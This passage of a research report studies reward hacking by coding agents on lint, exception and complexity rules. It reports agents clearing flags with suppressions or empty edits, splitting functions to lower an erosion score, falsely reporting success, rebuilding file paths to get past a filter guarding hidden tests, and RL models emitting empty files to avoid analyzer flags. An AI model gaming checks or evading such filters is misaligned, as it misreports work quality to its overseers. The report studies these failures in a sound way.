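A tie under either reward doesn't count as a reversal. The paper's example is a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the proxy scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though two clean rooms are worth more than one. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, there is no reversal.

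A lint task can be reduced to three outcomes. A failed edit scores 0 on the checks and 0 on intent, an empty edit scores 1 and 0, and an intended edit scores 1 and 1. Suppose there are only three agents, and each always produces a different one of these outcomes. The checks never rank a worse agent above a better one, although they give the empty and intended edits the same score, so the two measures are an unhackable pair for these agents. But real agents produce mixtures of outcomes. An agent that makes the intended edit 90% of the time and fails otherwise scores 0.9 on both measures. The checks rank it below an agent that always makes an empty edit, which scores 1 on the checks and 0 on intent.

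The two main theorems generalise this contrast. The first applies to any set of policies that includes all small variations around some policy, such as the set of all random mixtures. On such a set, two rewards that never conflict must rank the policies in the same order, unless one of the rewards is constant. Under the second theorem, every finite set of policies has a proxy that never conflicts with the true reward and is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

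*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later derived the first theorem from a more general theory and corrected the second. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each situation, and the second theorem fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. With only two policies, for instance, any proxy that ranks one above the other either matches the true ranking or reverses it.

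These theorems show that the checks can rank a worse agent above a better one, but not that an agent will turn into the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy is to leave the code alone, adding a `noqa` comment is no worse in that respect, because the test stays as strict as it was. Deleting the test or wrapping the call in `suppress` makes things worse. Under this definition, many empty edits are useless but are not hacks.

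Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, come closer to the argument about cost. They adapt a result from economics by Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In their model, an agent divides a limited budget of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. If *w* is the true importance of a quality and *r* its weight in the evaluation, the agent acts as if the quality's importance were

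λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)*w* if it doesn't.

(This *r* is unrelated to the probability above.) The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose that clearing flags and preserving intent matter equally, only the flags count in the evaluation, all the weights are 1, and λ is 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its effort on flags and 20% on intent, although an even split would be best.

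Wang and Huang conclude that any optimised agent will neglect what its evaluation leaves out. But they assume that λ is above zero, which is the point in dispute for a particular agent. The model also fits a single flag poorly. In the model, more effort always earns more, but a flag is either there or gone. Once it is gone, more effort can't improve the measured result, so an agent that gives any weight to intent has reason to put its remaining effort there. Neglect is more likely when effort runs short, for example when an agent has 80 flags to clear in one session.

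### How well the premises hold

No published study appears to have measured how much work individual lint edits take an agent, so the claim that agents choose the compliant edit requiring the least work is a hypothesis.

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) measured cost over whole runs. Even with the same task, model and surrounding software, a change in the instructions can alter how an agent searches, what it verifies and when it stops. The work an edit takes therefore depends on the prompt. If the prompt already makes the agent read the calling code, much of the extra work of serving the rule's intent is already done.

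*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) comes closest to measuring the effort involved. It introduces TRACE, a method for detecting models that exploit a loophole while their written reasoning appears innocent. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at different points and checks how early the partial reasoning is enough to earn the reward. A model that uses a loophole, such as a problem ID that gives away the answer, tends to need less of its reasoning. In coding tasks, TRACE improved detection by more than 30% over a monitor model that read the reasoning. This supports the idea that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the task, at least for the loopholes in those experiments. To apply the method to lint edits, a researcher could interrupt an agent after each command and record when it can first write each kind of edit.

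Instructions can state the intent behind a rule, and an agent may follow them, so the premise that agents respond only to flags and tests is also too strong. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) uses a design that could test this. It places a constraint in a project's instruction file, such as a ban on writing passwords into the source code, and measures whether agents drift from it towards a competing value such as convenience. For the exception rule, the instruction file could say that callers must be able to catch the error from a malformed settings file, and the pressure to satisfy the linter would compete with that instruction.

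Agents have presumably also learned good practice from their training data, which includes a lot of code that catches specific exceptions. An agent may therefore write a narrow handler first, without comparing the effort that different edits would take. In the stopping model, this makes *q* large. The agent may still name the wrong exception class, but that may be an honest mistake.

### Gaming or inability

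*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. The case study tested a coding agent, running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks in a company's business software. One policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The vendor records had a country field, but the agent's code searched the vendors' names for words such as "American" and "Northern". Across the tasks, the agent almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was correct. Faulty code raised an error that the agent could read, but most policy violations raised none.

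Ivanov and colleagues suggest that this can be seen as gaming, in which the agent treats working code as a substitute for a correct result. But they had withheld full documentation of the software, so the agent may not have known about the country field, and the finished code would look the same either way.

Running an agent twice on the same flag would give better evidence. In one run, the instructions ask only for a clean linter report and passing tests. In the other, they also state what the handler is for, without naming an exception class. The researcher then runs both edited tests on mutants such as the `TypeError` version of `load_config`. If only the second test rejects the mutants, the agent could find the right exception but didn't when it was given only the checks. If neither does, the agent was more likely unable to find it. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ in a similar way,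 by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

But a statement of purpose also gives the agent information. To check whether the model needed that information, the researcher could show `load_config` to the same model in a new session and ask which exceptions callers should expect. If it answers correctly, it could have worked out the right class from the code alone.

The agent's written reasoning is less reliable evidence. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes models that exploit a shortcut while producing plausible reasoning that conceals it. The errors left in the finished code can also mislead. An honest agent will sometimes choose a class that breaks a test, but it sees the failure and corrects it, so only mistakes that pass the tests remain. Gaming would leave the same kind of mistakes. A researcher would learn more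 from the agent's first draft, written before it has seen any test results.

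## Controlled experiments that show agents their complexity scores

An agent can bring a long function under a limit on cyclomatic complexity (branch points plus one) by removing unneeded branches or by splitting it into smaller functions that contain the same branches. As with exception rules, a linter accepts both. For complexity limits, though, researchers have run controlled experiments and graded the finished programs with tests hidden from the agent. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) reports a particularly detailed experiment.

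### Five versions of each task

Whenever an agent changed some code, a tool measured the functions it had just touched. A message about them then appeared in the text the agent read before its next command. Chapados and colleagues ran every task in five versions, or arms, which differed in that message:

- no message;
- a reminder, with general advice on writing readable and testable code but no measurements;
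- the same advice plus a complexity report, which listed each changed function with a complexity above 6 and set 6 as the target;
- the same advice plus a coverage report, which listed each changed function with new or edited lines that the agent's own tests did not run, and set zero such lines as the target;
- the same advice plus both reports.

The reminder works like a placebo. An agent that reads about simplicity after every edit may write simpler code even if nobody measures it, and comparing the report arms with the reminder arm removes that effect. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the measurements, because the task prompt in the report arms also included a paragraph defining the metric.

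The experiment used four models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash) and three sets of long Python tasks. In Commit0, the agent rebuilds one of 25 libraries from its specification. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), the agent builds a program in three to eight stages, called checkpoints, each of which extends the specification. The agent keeps its files between checkpoints but starts a new conversation at each one. In SWE-EVO, the agent updates an existing project to its next release.

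The reports contained neither the hidden tests nor the score that the researchers used to judge structure. On Commit0, the researchers tried to keep the tests hidden with a filter that blocked file paths containing certain words, but agents routinely got around it by assembling the paths from pieces. Chapados and colleagues excluded 36 runs in which agents had reached hidden material or finished library code. On the other two benchmarks, the operating system blocked every attempt to reach the hidden files.

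### What the erosion index measures

The score for structure was erosion, which Orlanski and colleagues devised because agents tend to patch new logic into functions that are already long. Each function has a mass, its complexity *c* times the square root of its number of lines *n*. Erosion is the share of the program's mass that sits in functions above a complexity of 10:

*E* = (sum of *c*√*n* over functions with *c* > 10) / (sum of *c*√*n* over all functions).

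The cutoff follows Radon, a popular complexity tool. Chapados and colleagues kept it and left test code out of the sums.

Take a program with three functions, in which `main` calls `parse` and `validate` twice each, once for the default settings and once for the user's. An agent splits `parse` into three:

| Function | Mass before the split | Mass after the split |
|---|---|---|
| `parse` | 15 × √64 = 120 | 6 × √36 = 36 |
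| `parse_header` | – | 6 × √16 = 24 |
| `parse_row` | – | 5 × √16 = 20 |
| `validate` | 12 × √25 = 60 | 60 |
| `main` | 4 × √25 = 20 | 20 |
| All functions | 200 | 160 |
| Functions above 10 | 180 | 60 |
| Erosion | 0.90 | 0.375 |

The program has 28 branch points both before and after the split. If the agent also splits `validate` into two functions of moderate complexity, erosion drops to zero, but the program still has 28 branch points.

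The index can even give a split a better score than a real simplification. Suppose the agent leaves `parse` in one piece but replaces nine of its 14 branches with a lookup table, leaving it with 36 lines and a complexity of 6. The program then has only 19 branch points, but its erosion is 60/116, or 0.52. The split scored better because its two helpers add mass below the cutoff, which lowers the share above it.

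Splitting a function can still be a good edit. A programmer can read and test `parse_header` on its own, which is much of the reason for having a complexity limit. Whether a particular split produces functions that can be understood and tested separately depends on where the agent cuts, which the formula doesn't measure.

### What the reports did to structure

Complexity reports lowered erosion for every model on both Commit0 and SlopCodeBench, compared with the reminder:

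| Model | Commit0: erosion with reminder | Commit0: change with complexity report | SlopCodeBench: erosion with reminder | SlopCodeBench: change with complexity report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.251 | −0.123 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM | 0.231 | −0.120 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Haiku | 0.122 | −0.070 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| Luna | 0.311 | −0.266 | 0.696 | −0.692 |
| Pooled | – | −0.112 | – | −0.246 |

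The 95% intervals for these changes all exclude zero. The pooled figure for SlopCodeBench is lower than the rows above it might suggest, because pooling gives more weight to precise estimates and most of the weight goes to Haiku. Haiku had almost no erosion left to remove, since the general advice had already lowered it by 0.383. For the other three models, the advice alone lowered erosion by between 0.133 and 0.202.

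The complexity reports had a tiny effect on SWE-EVO, where most of the final code had been written before the agent started. Average erosion was about 0.33, and the reports lowered erosion by a pooled 0.004. The interval excluded zero for only two of the four models.

The agents acted on the complexity report. On SlopCodeBench they returned to 87–94% of the functions it had flagged, and 94–97% of flagged functions ended within the limit. On Commit0 the share of flagged functions that ended within the limit ranged from 46% for DeepSeek to 94% for Luna. When agents received only the reminder, 1–18% of the over-limit functions they edited ended within the limit. Agents that received both reports responded less strongly to the complexity table than agents that received it alone.

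Coverage reports alone made structure worse. Pooled erosion on SlopCodeBench rose by 0.057, with clear increases for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, even though these agents had the same advice about simplifying functions. Perhaps they put their effort into tests instead of refactoring, but the experiment can't confirm that. Coverage often improved. DeepSeek raised the coverage of 95% of the incompletely covered functions it edited, compared with 17% under the reminder. But coverage doesn't measure how well tests check results, so those figures don't show that the tests became stricter.

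In *Wily*, Shaw and Beheshti (2026) also found a reduction in complexity. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects. After each candidate patch, the agent saw how the patch had changed the code's complexity and could revise it. Complexity grew 10–27% less than when agents saw only test results, and the share of issues they resolved fell by less than 1.3 percentage points. The experiment did not test a reminder about complexity without the scores, so some of the reduction may have come from simply mentioning complexity, as most of Haiku's did on SlopCodeBench.

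### What the reports did to correctness

Splitting a function can break it, so the hidden tests matter as much as the erosion score. Chapados and colleagues detected no change in the pooled share of hidden tests passed. Compared with the reminder, complexity reports raised that share by 1.0 percentage point on Commit0 (95% interval −2.0 to +4.0) and 0.3 percentage points on SlopCodeBench (−1.2 to +1.8).

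The results are less certain for individual models and for the two reports combined. On each benchmark, the data for at least one model are compatible with a loss of six points or more with both reports. For GLM on SWE-EVO, the interval runs from −31 to +34 points, so the data are compatible with either a large loss or a large gain.

On SlopCodeBench, the combined reports may have slightly reduced correctness. The simple pooled estimate is a loss of 1.7 points, with an interval that just includes zero. A statistical model fitted to the individual test counts gives an odds ratio of 0.82, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.96. At that ratio, a 75% chance of passing a hidden test would fall to about 71%. When Chapados and colleagues substituted pessimistic values for runs that produced no result, the loss grew to between 2.3 and 4.0 points and became statistically significant. The paper's abstract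 describes complexity feedback as having no effect on correctness, which fits the results for the complexity report alone better than those for the combined reports.

Making the code simpler also did not make the programs more correct. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (2025) had reported that feeding complexity values back to a model improved correctness, but mainly for GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model with plenty of room to improve. GPT-4o improved little on the study's LeetCode problems. Chapados and colleagues suspect that low complexity helps only in much larger programs. They also note that many failures come from misread specifications or missed edge cases in code that is already simple.

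### Undoing the splits

Since a split can lower erosion without removing a branch, Chapados and colleagues checked how much of the reduction depended on splitting. The audit works on pairs of finished programs for the same task, one from a report arm and one from the reminder arm:

1. Compute the erosion of both programs and take the difference.
2. In both programs, find every function that has only one call site, and treat its body as if it stood inside its caller.
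3. Recompute erosion and take the difference again.
4. Divide the new difference by the old one to get the share of the reduction that remains.

In the example above, `parse_header` and `parse_row` each have one call site, so the audit folds them back into `parse`. The complexity of `parse` returns to 15, and erosion returns to about 0.90. The audit would leave the lookup table unchanged because there is nothing to fold back. It would also leave a helper in place if both `parse` and `validate` called it.

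On Commit0, between 3% and 46% of the reduction remained, depending on the model and on whether the agent had received one report or two. On SlopCodeBench, only 8–18% remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, so most of the improvement in their scores depended on functions with a single caller. Haiku kept at least two thirds of its reduction on SlopCodeBench, but its original reduction was small.

The audit doesn't show that most of the improvement was gaming, because it doesn't distinguish well-chosen helpers from meaningless ones and it includes helpers that the libraries' original authors wrote. Chapados and colleagues call it a sensitivity check and don't claim that it measures the effect of splitting.

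Splitting a function doesn't change the total number of branches in a program, so that total helps show whether agents removed branches or only moved them. On SlopCodeBench, it fell by 14–21% for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. Branches per thousand lines also fell, so the drop was not just a result of shorter programs. These agents removed some branches and moved others. On Commit0, Luna's programs had 16% fewer branches, but the totals for DeepSeek and GLM stayed within about 4% of the reminder arm, so their lower erosion there came almost entirely from rearranging code.

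Rearranging code can still serve the purpose of the limit. In a manual review of the 20 largest reductions from the DeepSeek and GLM runs, 17 had divided the code into named concepts that a programmer could test separately. Those 17 edits aren't gaming as this report defines it, even though the audit would undo many of them. The review was meant as an illustration, and the largest reductions may not be typical, so 3 in 20 shouldn't be taken as the rate at which agents split functions badly.

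### Advice in every message

Agents always received complexity tables with advice, which was the same in every message, including the reminder. It told them to extract coherent responsibilities into clearly named helpers and to write tests that check results, including on error paths. It also warned them not to add arbitrary one-line wrappers, scatter related logic across meaningless helpers, delete required behaviour or weaken tests. Correctness came first, and agents could finish with functions above the limit.

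The comparison therefore shows what measurements add to good advice. The experiment didn't test how agents respond to a limit without advice, which is how a linter usually presents one. It also had no arm that stated the limit of 6 without measuring anything, so it can't separate the effect of having a target from the effect of seeing a score.

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a developer's account of building a web application with several agents, includes an anecdote about agents raising a complexity limit. The developer had added guidance to many of the linter's messages and allowed agents to raise a numerical limit slightly if refactoring was unnecessary or impossible. Agents frequently raised the complexity limit, which they did with no other rule. The developer later found that the complexity rule was the one without guidance, so the agents had no instruction to treat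 raising the limit as a rare exception. When nudged, they suggested good refactorings, so they had evidently been able to produce the better edit but had settled for the easier one.

The same account describes a problem with splitting code that complexity scores don't measure. Limits on the length of files and functions led agents to break the user interface into smaller and smaller components. This produced some useful refactoring, but the components also began to pass long lists of properties down a growing chain.

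### Instructions without measurements

Orlanski and colleagues instead tested advice without scores. Their baseline prompt contained only instructions to solve the task and keep track of dependencies. An "anti-slop" prompt added a list of habits to avoid, including huge functions, heavy nesting, trivial wrappers and large numbers of helpers. With a "plan-first" prompt, they instructed the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor.

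| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Checkpoints with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Baseline | 0.64 | 11.2% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 11.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Baseline | 0.51 | 10.7% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 9.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Baseline | 0.49 | 14.8% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 8.2% |

Both prompts lowered erosion for all three models. They also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average, and agents passed fewer checkpoints in five of the six comparisons. The pass rates are low because a checkpoint counts as passed only if every test passes, including those from earlier checkpoints. The plan-first prompt did slightly better than the baseline on tests of the core functionality alone.

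The prompts improved the initial code much more than they slowed its deterioration. Code still got worse as agents extended it, except that GPT-5.4 under the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it started with. Under the baseline prompt, erosion rose in 77% of runs across 15 models. In one of these runs, the complexity of Claude Opus 4.7's `main` function grew from 13 to 92 over eight checkpoints. In the experiment by Chapados and colleagues, agents that received complexity reports kept erosion at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. The two studies used different models, so the gap can't be attributed to the reports alone, but a report after each edit gives the agent a chance to correct a function before building on it.

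The problem persists in newer models. On a later SlopCodeBench leaderboard from Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra has an erosion of 0.56 or 0.70, depending on its settings, and Claude Opus 5.5 has 0.70. The 473 human-maintained Python projects that Orlanski and colleagues examined averaged 0.34.

Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation between the erosion score at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next (−0.02), and only a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted cost much better (0.50). *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) compared four sets of instructions on eleven measures of structure and found that the effect of the wording depended on the architecture of the program the agent was changing. Its estimates for the erosion index were in the opposite direction from its main comparison.

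### Whether cleaner code helps the next agent

A complexity limit is supposed to make later work easier. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested this with six minimal pairs, each made up of two versions of a repository that behave alike but differ in how many warnings an analyzer raises. Both work for SonarSource, which makes the analyzer. Agents created three of the pairs by cleaning up a messy repository and three by making a clean one messier. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 trials in all.

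The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on cleaner code and 92.1% on messier code, which is no real difference. But on the cleaner versions it used 7% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Individual tasks varied widely. Of the 27 tasks designed to show a difference, 16 took fewer input tokens on the cleaner version and 11 took more.

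The saving disappeared on the 13 tasks that ran through very complex functions or classes. The agent used about as many tokens on either version and opened 11% more files on the cleaner one. Trivedi and Schmitt attribute this to the cleanup's use of extracted helpers, which spread complexity over more methods without eliminating it. Two of their cases show that the result depends on how the code is split. In one project, the cleanup replaced two enormous functions with short ones that handed each case to a named helper. The agent could search for the right helper by name, and used 35% fewer input tokens. In another, the cleanup added helpers around the central logic but left that logic unchanged, so the agent had more code to look through and used 8% more input tokens.

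The cleanups are also examples of agents clearing flags. In the three repositories that agents cleaned, the number of warnings fell by 72–88%, while cognitive complexity, a related measure that also penalises nesting, fell by only 5–9% when measured per thousand lines. Much of the work was small edits, such as deleting commented-out code, and the agents declined to fix a handful of the largest structures. Trivedi and Schmitt treated two versions as equivalent if they passed the same tests, or slightly modified tests, at equal coverage, but such versions may still differ in behaviour that no test checks.

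In two of the pairs, the versions had similar amounts of commentary, so removing `noqa` comments, "TODO" notes and similar markers was almost the only change. The difference in token use between the cleaner and messier versions stayed about the same, so old suppressions seem to have had little effect on how later agents worked, at least in those repositories.

Each task in the minimal-pair study started from a fixed version of the code, so small gains or losses could not accumulate. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) addresses this by measuring how well later agents do on the code an earlier agent changed. It found that benchmarks that start every task from human-written code overstate what agents can sustain on their own. The same method could show whether splitting code to meet a complexity limit helps later agents or only improves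 the score.

### Why the results don't carry over to exception rules

None of these experiments gave agents a rule about exception handlers. The closest was a line in the anti-slop prompt against abnormal `try`/`catch` blocks, but Orlanski and colleagues tested the prompt as a whole, so its results can't be attributed to that line.

A correct split leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so hidden tests are a reasonable check on it. But narrowing a handler can change what the program does, as it did in `start_server`, so hidden tests help only if they trigger the errors concerned. They don't help if the flagged handler is in a test, because they check only the program. An agent that wrapped its own tests in `suppress(Exception)` would score as well as one that kept them strict. The erosion index also excludes test code.

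Complexity and coverage targets could even encourage broad handlers. Suppose an agent has written this code, and its only test of the error handling uses a malformed file:

```python
try:
    config = load_config(path)
except FileNotFoundError:
    config = DEFAULTS
except ConfigError:
    config = DEFAULTS
```

A coverage report would list the line under `FileNotFoundError` because no test runs it. The agent could add a test with a missing file. If it instead merged the two handlers into a single `except Exception`, the existing test would run every line. The merge would also lower the function's complexity by one if the complexity tool counts each `except` clause as a branch. Both scores would then improve, even though the program would now hide the `TypeError` bug from the earlier example.

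## Analyzer counts as a selection target and as a training reward

Chapados and colleagues showed agents their scores and let them decide what to change. A developer can also use the scores to select code, by generating several versions of a program with a model and keeping the one with the fewest flags, or to train the model to write code with few flags. Either way, the resulting code will score well on the analyzer, so researchers need a different measure to find out whether it is also better code.

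*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving the code that language models write. Only 70 measured any quality besides the one their technique targeted. These counts are approximate because Kadam, the paper's only author, used language models to screen the studies and extract their findings. A colleague who checked a sample agreed with the model about the direction of an effect in 79% of cases. The paper also reports new experiments, which don't depend on those extractions.

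### A feedback loop and best-of-n sampling at equal cost

In an analyzer feedback loop, the model writes a program, then revises it in response to an analyzer's findings. Kadam used Pylint, Bandit (which looks for security flaws) and Safety (which looks for vulnerable packages). The model saw at most three findings per round, with security findings first. The loop kept a revision only if it had fewer findings and passed the public tests, which were the examples in the task description. Four model calls allow a first draft and up to three revisions.

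In best-of-n sampling, the model writes *n* programs independently, without access to the analyzer's findings. A script discards the programs that fail the public tests and keeps the one with the lowest weighted count of findings. With *n* = 4, this takes as many model calls as the loop.

The equal budget matters because extra tries help almost any technique. For example, an instruction to write maintainable code seemed to reduce issues when the model could write four programs and keep the best. With a single call, the same instruction increased issues for all four models that Kadam tested.

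The table compares the methods on those models. Issues are SonarQube's maintainability warnings per thousand lines. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated each program's readability and maintainability from 1 to 5.

| Model | Issues: single call | Issues: best of four | Issues: loop | Judge: single call | Judge: best of four | Judge: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
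| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

The loop left about half as many issues as best-of-four, but the judge rated the loop's code lower on every model. On three of the four models, the judge preferred the loop's code to the code from a single call. The loop may improve code, but less than using the same number of calls to generate more samples.

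SonarQube's count is not independent, because SonarQube also reads the reports of the three analyzers that drove the loop. Kadam therefore compared the loop with best-of-four on four measures that neither method optimised: cognitive complexity, the judge's score and two security benchmarks that run tests or attacks against the code. In the 16 comparisons across four models, the loop did better in one, worse in five and about the same in ten.

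Training gave similar results. Kadam trained the two Gemma models with three methods that rewarded or imitated code with few findings, then sampled four programs from each trained model. The best method, reinforcement learning, left 6.3 and 6.7 fewer issues per thousand lines than best-of-four with the untrained models. On the independent measures, each training method matched best-of-four in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was always a judge score, which rose with two methods and fell with the third. Apart from these exceptions, the loop and the training methods beat best-of-n only on their own analyzers' counts.

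Kadam rated 440 of the programs by hand without knowing which method had produced them, and programs with fewer issues tended to get higher ratings (a rank correlation of −0.81). But the loop's programs, with half the issues, got slightly lower average ratings than those from best-of-four, though the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. An analyzer's count that is a good guide to code in general can therefore be a poor one when a model has revised the code to lower the count.

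A likely reason is that best-of-n chooses among programs that the model wrote without seeing the findings, so a low count may still reflect careful work. The loop shows the model which lines were flagged, and a small edit to them is enough to remove the finding. This is the difference between Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional and causal variants of Goodhart's law, although the experiments don't test this explanation.

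Kadam also compared 66 published techniques with best-of-n on Gemma 4 31B. One did clearly better on its main target, and 22 did clearly worse. Chance alone would produce about two clear wins. Of the 29 security techniques, 23 produced fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n, but only six produced a larger share of programs that both worked and withstood security tests.

### The effect on correctness

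The loop never kept a revision that failed the public tests, but it could still break a program in ways that only hidden tests detected. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, the loop's pass rate was lower than a single call's by 9.9 percentage points with Gemma 4 31B, 6.2 points with Opus 5.5, and 5.1 points with Gemma 4 26B. With gpt-oss-120b, it was 3.6 points higher.

Kadam warns against reading too much into these losses. HumanEval+ is old enough that the models have probably seen its problems in training, and revising a memorized correct solution may only make it worse. The two models with the largest losses also started at about 96%, which left them far more room to get worse than to improve.

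On programming contests held after July 1, 2026, which none of the models can have seen in training, no technique differed detectably from a single call on any of the four models. The margin of error was about six points, so a loss as large as Gemma 4 31B's would have shown up, but a smaller one might not have.

On DeepSWE, a set of larger repository tasks released in July 2026, the loop lowered Opus 5.5's pass rate from 75.2% to 66.2% but had no detectable effect on the other three models. Three other techniques also lowered Opus 5.5's pass rate, by about seven or eight points, so the analyzer may not be the cause.

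Best-of-n has a similar weakness. As it sampled more programs, issue counts kept falling, but both Gemma models passed fewer hidden HumanEval+ tests. Kadam links this to the false passes that Stroebl and colleagues found when resampling.

One study in the review bears more directly on exception handlers. It had a model try to improve code over several rounds and added a static analyzer as a gate. The gate raised the rate of hidden deterioration from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the analyzer's rules did not detect when the model removed defensive logic, a category that includes many exception handlers.

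### Checking cleared warnings by hand

*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) offers evidence that an agent can clear warnings without much gaming. The agent handles SonarQube warnings in Java projects one at a time. It reads the rule's documentation and explores the code to decide whether the warning is justified, then fixes the code if it is and suppresses the warning if it isn't. A separate program accepts the edit only if the project builds, the warning is gone, no new ones have appeared, and the tests pass.

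The program accepted edits for 968 of 1,000 warnings. Joos and colleagues also inspected 291 warnings by hand, each from a different rule. The agent had produced an accepted edit for 89.0% of them and a correct one for 86.3%, so about 97% of the accepted edits in this sample were correct. That rate depends on the researchers' judgement of their own system, but it is far higher than one would expect if agents routinely chose empty edits.

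Suppressions need this kind of inspection most because they pass all three automatic checks whether or not the warning was justified. The agent suppressed the warnings it considered false positives, about 30% of the total. In the inspected sample, it correctly judged whether a warning was justified 91.8% of the time.

An earlier system, CORE, did much worse. Kadam reports that reviewers in CORE's user study rejected 55% of the revisions that satisfied CodeQL. According to Joos and colleagues, CORE relied on a language model to rank candidate fixes and did not test them systematically. Testing may explain some of the gap, but the two studies also used different analyzers and reviewers.

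### How flags become a reward

Reinforcement learning can build the same selection into a model. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, introduced a method called REAL and used it to train three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a program for a task.
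2. An analyzer checks the program. The quality reward *q* is 1 if the analyzer finds no defect and 0 if it finds any.
3. Unit tests run the program. The test reward *f* is the share of tests that pass.
4. The two rewards are combined as *r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*f*, where α is a number between 0 and 1. Code that cannot run gets −1 instead.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make programs with high rewards more likely.

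Yao and colleagues used MyPy as the analyzer for maintainability. It checks type annotations, which state what kind of value a Python function takes and returns. For security, they built their own detectors.

Early experiments used only the quality reward. The model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, which left the analyzer nothing to flag. The paper gives no figures for those runs, but a small calculation shows why this happens. The table scores five programs in three ways: by flags alone, by the average of the two rewards (α = 0.5), and by a rule that gives 1 only if there are no flags and every test passes.

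| Program | *q* | *f* | Flags alone | Average | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No flags, passes half the tests | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| One flag, passes every test | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flag suppressed, passes every test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No flags, passes every test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward depends only on analyzer flags, an empty file gets the maximum. It is also the safest choice for a model that is still learning, because such a model will sometimes write code with flags. Averaging in the test results helps, but an empty file still ties with a program that works perfectly and has one flag.

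Whether the test term is enough depends on how good the model's real attempts are. Suppose a share *p* of its programs have no flags and they pass a share *f* of the tests on average. Real attempts then earn more than empty files if

α*p* + (1 − α)*f* > α.

With α = 0.5, this means *p* + *f* must be above 1. Before training, the smallest REAL model wrote flag-free programs for about 22% of the maintainability tasks and solved about 20% of them. It probably passed somewhat more than 20% of the tests, but *p* + *f* was still well below 1. At that point, it could have earned a higher reward by always writing an empty file, unless empty files incurred the penalty for code that cannot run.

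Yao and colleagues nevertheless avoided the collapse, probably because the model could learn to remove flags while still trying to pass the tests. Once nearly all of its programs are free of flags, a program that passes even a few tests earns more than an empty file. Requiring both rewards removes the incentive to submit an empty file from the start, because such a file then earns nothing. But a weak model may also earn nothing for its honest attempts and so have nothing to learn from.

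If the analyzer honours suppressions, none of the three rewards distinguishes them from real fixes. The test term excludes empty programs but not empty edits.

### What the quality reward did to larger models

Yao and colleagues later measured the effect of training on flags alone. These are their results on the maintainability tasks:

| Model size (parameters) | Solved / no flags before training | Solved / no flags after training on flags alone | Solved / no flags after training on both |
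|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20% / 22% | 4% / 100% | 31% / 96% |
| 3 billion | 50% / 14% | 47% / 94% | 55% / 93% |
| 7 billion | 59% / 16% | 56% / 94% | 67% / 92% |

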